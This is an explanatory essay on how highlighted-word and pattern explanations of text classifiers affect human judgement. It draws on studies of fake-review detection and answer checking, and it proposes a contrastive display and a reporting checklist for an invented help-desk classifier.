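It does show that a pattern can sound reasonable and be useless. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models, was right 67 percent of the time with no patterns and 70 percent with patterns based on the classifier's words. Its accuracy was only 60 percent with patterns it had proposed from general knowledge, and 63 percent with patterns from 60 sample reviews. The word list evidently contained information that the language model didn't have.

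The word "Chicago" is little help in identifying fake reviews from other cities, which name Houston, New York or Los Angeles instead. Qu and colleagues trained three classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews from those cities.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy | Fakes it caught | "Fake" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74% | 60% | 84% |
| Patterns | 72% | 86% | 67% |
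| Both | 78% | 67% | 86% |

Adding the patterns to the words helped. The patterns alone caught many more fakes than the words did but also flagged more genuine reviews, so accuracy was slightly lower. Some of the benefit may come from review length rather than the patterns. A review's score for a pattern was the probability that a language model, prompted to write a review with that pattern, would produce exactly that text. This is a product of one probability per word, so it shrinks as a review gets longer, and the classifier could have used the scores as a measure of length.

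These explanations describe the reviews, and nobody has shown that they are faithful to the classifier. The logistic regression has a single weight for "Chicago", whether or not the word is part of a hotel's name. The word would count against a guest who wrote "We loved our first trip to Chicago", and a note beside it about repeating brand names would be wrong for that review. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

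### What readers did with the bare words

Qu and colleagues then showed eight people genuine and fake reviews, each with the classifier's prediction. The participants knew that the classifier could be wrong. In one phase they saw only highlighted words, and in the other they also saw each word's pattern.

All eight said the bare highlights confused them. They tried to work out why the classifier had picked those words, and their guesses were often speculative and differed from person to person. When the guesses failed, some people ignored the highlights, and others settled on reasons that had no basis in how the classifier worked.

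With the patterns, all eight began to reason about habits of writing instead of single words. Seven accepted the patterns that agreed with their rules of thumb and rejected others. Qu and colleagues call this calibrated trust, but calibration means relying on a classifier more when it is right than when it is wrong, and interviews can't measure that. These rules of thumb may also be a poor basis for judging the patterns, since untrained people are bad at spotting fake reviews.

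A larger study by Qu, Arguello and Wang gives better evidence that the patterns are useful. In it, 220 online participants looked for fake reviews without help from a classifier. Those who had received the patterns did significantly better than those who had seen only the predictive words. The patterns therefore taught people something about fake reviews, which is different from explaining a classifier's decision.

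The same problem occurs in simpler tasks. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024), "problems" counts toward a positive review because satisfied customers write "no problems". Showing the neighbouring word explains this, but it wouldn't explain "Chicago", because the habit that makes "Chicago" predictive isn't visible in the words next to it.

### Colours distort the scores

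Readers can also misjudge how high a word's score is. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed people texts with coloured words and asked how important each word had been to the model. The answers depended partly on irrelevant features such as word length, even though the colour showed each word's importance directly. Bar charts reduced some of these distortions.

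A follow-up by the same group, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the colour of neighbouring words also changed how important a word seemed. The effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and whether the two words formed a phrase. In "credit card", a strong colour on "credit" might change how important "card" seems. This is a reason to give a phrase one score and one colour if the method allows it.

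The colour scale can also mislead readers. If the software always gives the top word in a message the darkest shade, a message whose highest score is 0.1 will look as clear-cut as one whose highest score is 3. Using the same scale for every message avoids this problem. Sarpong and Commey ask anyone who publishes scores to state whether they have normalised, clipped or recoloured them.

### Do highlights lead to better decisions?

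In an early study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to decide whether reviews from the same Chicago collection were genuine, with varying amounts of help from a linear classifier. Highlighted words alone improved their decisions slightly, while the predicted label improved them a great deal. The highlights didn't show which class a word supported, because that would have given away the prediction. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to highlights, but it also suggests that people gained mainly by following the label. If a classifier is much better than its users, they can improve just by copying it, without understanding its predictions.

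Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions and made them rely too much on the AI. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the AI together outperform either alone. This somewhat supports showing similar past messages at a help desk, provided those messages played a part in the classification.

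Two more recent studies used highlights in answers written by language models. Both measured whether people could find errors, which is often what an explanation is for, although the highlights were not word scores from a classifier.

In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the model marked the key facts in a question and the statements in its answer that used them. The researchers chose 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic and reading questions and copied each one without the highlights. Each of 63 students then judged ten answers, with or without highlights, and had up to two minutes for each answer.

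| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

Highlights cut checking time by nearly a quarter, but they also made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. People may have saved some of that time by skipping checks.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice because models are right more often than they are wrong. By their figures, this holds if more than about 75 percent of the answers are right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, users with highlights would reject about 140 of those instead of 191, and accept about 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. They would make 185 mistakes instead of 219, but they would catch fewer of the model's errors, which makes highlights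 harmful if catching errors is the purpose of checking. Users varied so much that the 5-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, while the 17-point drop on wrong answers probably isn't.

Highlights that marked possible errors produced better results in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people used AI-written answers to complete a quiz about a fictional company's documents. Many of the answers contained planted errors, and participants could check them against the documents. GPT-5 flagged sentences that contradicted the documents or went beyond them, and about 97 percent of its labels were correct.

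Each participant used four displays, with 20 answers per display and three quiz questions per answer. Participants got 78 percent of the questions right without highlights, 84 percent with suspect sentences highlighted in one colour, and 87.5 percent with separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements. Scores were clearly higher with every highlighted display than without highlights. There were few participants, but the 960 trials they completed partly make up for this.

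Adding a written explanation of each flag didn't raise the score further (87 percent), although participants ranked the displays with more information as more useful. Asking people what they find useful is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well they do. Participants also opened the documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

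Highlights were less helpful when they were wrong. In one round, Kamei and colleagues deliberately flagged half of the answers incorrectly. Participants got 79 percent of the questions about those answers right, compared with 90 percent for the rest. The result is preliminary because this round always came last and the two halves contained different answers.

Perhaps the two studies differ because Nguyen's highlights marked support for an answer, while Kamei's marked places where it might be wrong. This is only a guess, since the tasks and participants also differed. If it is right, listing only the words in favour of Billing is the riskier design, because it gives readers reasons to agree without showing them what might be wrong.

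### Explanations that people prefer

The gap between ratings and results also affects how to read *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026), a study of fake reviews. The researchers interviewed ten people, who said they look for first-hand detail, a coherent story, believable emotion and signs of the writer's motives when they judge reviews. The researchers put these cues into instructions for a language model, which wrote explanations of the classifier's decisions.

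Another 166 people rated both these written explanations and words highlighted by layer-wise relevance propagation. They found the written explanations more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and persuasive, and more helpful for making decisions.

Naveed and colleagues argue that explanations should help people make sense of a decision, and that highlighted words often don't because fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary. The confusion over "Chicago" supports this. But an explanation built from what people already believe about fake reviews is likely to seem sensible whatever the classifier did. If the classifier had relied on the word "Chicago", people might still give high trust ratings to an explanation that cited missing first-hand detail. That would be a serious problem for a hotel guest who wanted to dispute the removal of a genuine review.

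Written explanations can still be useful if the display keeps them separate from the scores. For example, it could show "Chicago" with its contribution, and a separate note that fake reviews in the training data often repeat the hotel's name.

### What to show beside the list

For the help desk's message about the crash and the double charge, a list of "refund", "charged" and "invoice" leaves out the words that favor Technical. Showing those words too lets the reader weigh the evidence for both classes. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested a similar idea on fake hotel reviews. Giving people an explanation for the opposite prediction reduced their overreliance on the model without lowering their accuracy. The opposing explanations came from a second model that disagreed with the first, so the study only indirectly supports showing opposing words from a single model.

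The display should also name the class it compares with. Buçinca (2025) criticises "unilateral" explanations, which justify the AI's choice without addressing what the user wants to know, and instead explains why the AI chose its answer over the one the user would have picked. The runner-up class is a sensible default, but the program should let users switch the comparison. For example, if the program chose Billing with Technical as the runner-up, a member of staff who would have sent the message to Sales needs to see the words that favour Billing over Sales.

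The invented example below shows how this could look for the customer's message. "Crashed" contributes 0.7 and "app" 0.3 to the Technical score, and the other figures are the same as before.

| For Billing over Technical | For Technical over Billing |
|---|---|
| refund 1.4 | crashed 0.7 |
| charged 0.9 | app 0.3 |
| invoice 0.7 | |

A caption could then give the test results: "This message would still go to Billing without 'refund', but it would go to Technical without both 'refund' and 'charged'. Deleting the three Billing words lowers the probability of Billing by 63 percentage points, compared with an average of 12 for deleting three random words. These scores describe how the program behaves, not whether Billing is the right desk."

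Evidence supports each sentence in that caption. It would not support "The program chose Billing because the customer wants a refund," which is a claim about reasoning. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating a feature's score as a measure of its importance in the real world. A high score for "Chicago" doesn't mean that mentioning the city makes a review dishonest.

### A checklist, filled in

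Readers need more detail than fits in a caption to reproduce or challenge the list. Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) propose ten items to report with any set of attributions. The table lists them for the same message. All the entries are invented, and the classifier is a logistic regression with no bias terms.

| Item | Entry for this message |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and score explained | Logistic regression trained on 30,000 labelled messages; the Billing score minus the Technical score |
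| 2. Features and display | Whole words; signed scores on the same scale for every message |
| 3. Reference | An empty message, which scores 0 for every class |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | Deletion of every occurrence of the word |
| 5. Path or sampling | None; each score is a word count times a difference between two weights |
| 6. Guarantees | The scores add up to Billing's lead of 2.0, and deleting a word changes the lead by exactly its score |
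| 7. Approximation and randomness | None |
| 8. Sanity check | Random weights change the scores, as they must when the scores come directly from the weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deleting the top three words lowers the probability of Billing more than deleting any other three; "refund" ranks first in nine of ten retrained copies |
| 10. Known weaknesses | "Refund" and "charged" often occur together, so training could have divided the weight between them differently; 17 of 20 fault reports that mention refunds also went to Billing |

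The last entry is the one a manager most needs to see, because nothing in the other nine hints at those misdirected fault reports.

Several entries are short only because the classifier is additive. For a neural classifier explained with LIME, item 4 would need the bandwidth, item 7 would need the number of altered messages, the random seed and how much the scores vary between runs, and item 8 would become a real test.

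Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and none of its ten items covers whether readers understand the result. The company could test this by showing staff the list without the caption and asking where the program would send the message if the customer had not written "refund". The correct answer is still Billing. If most staff answer Technical, the list is leading them to overestimate how much that word matters.
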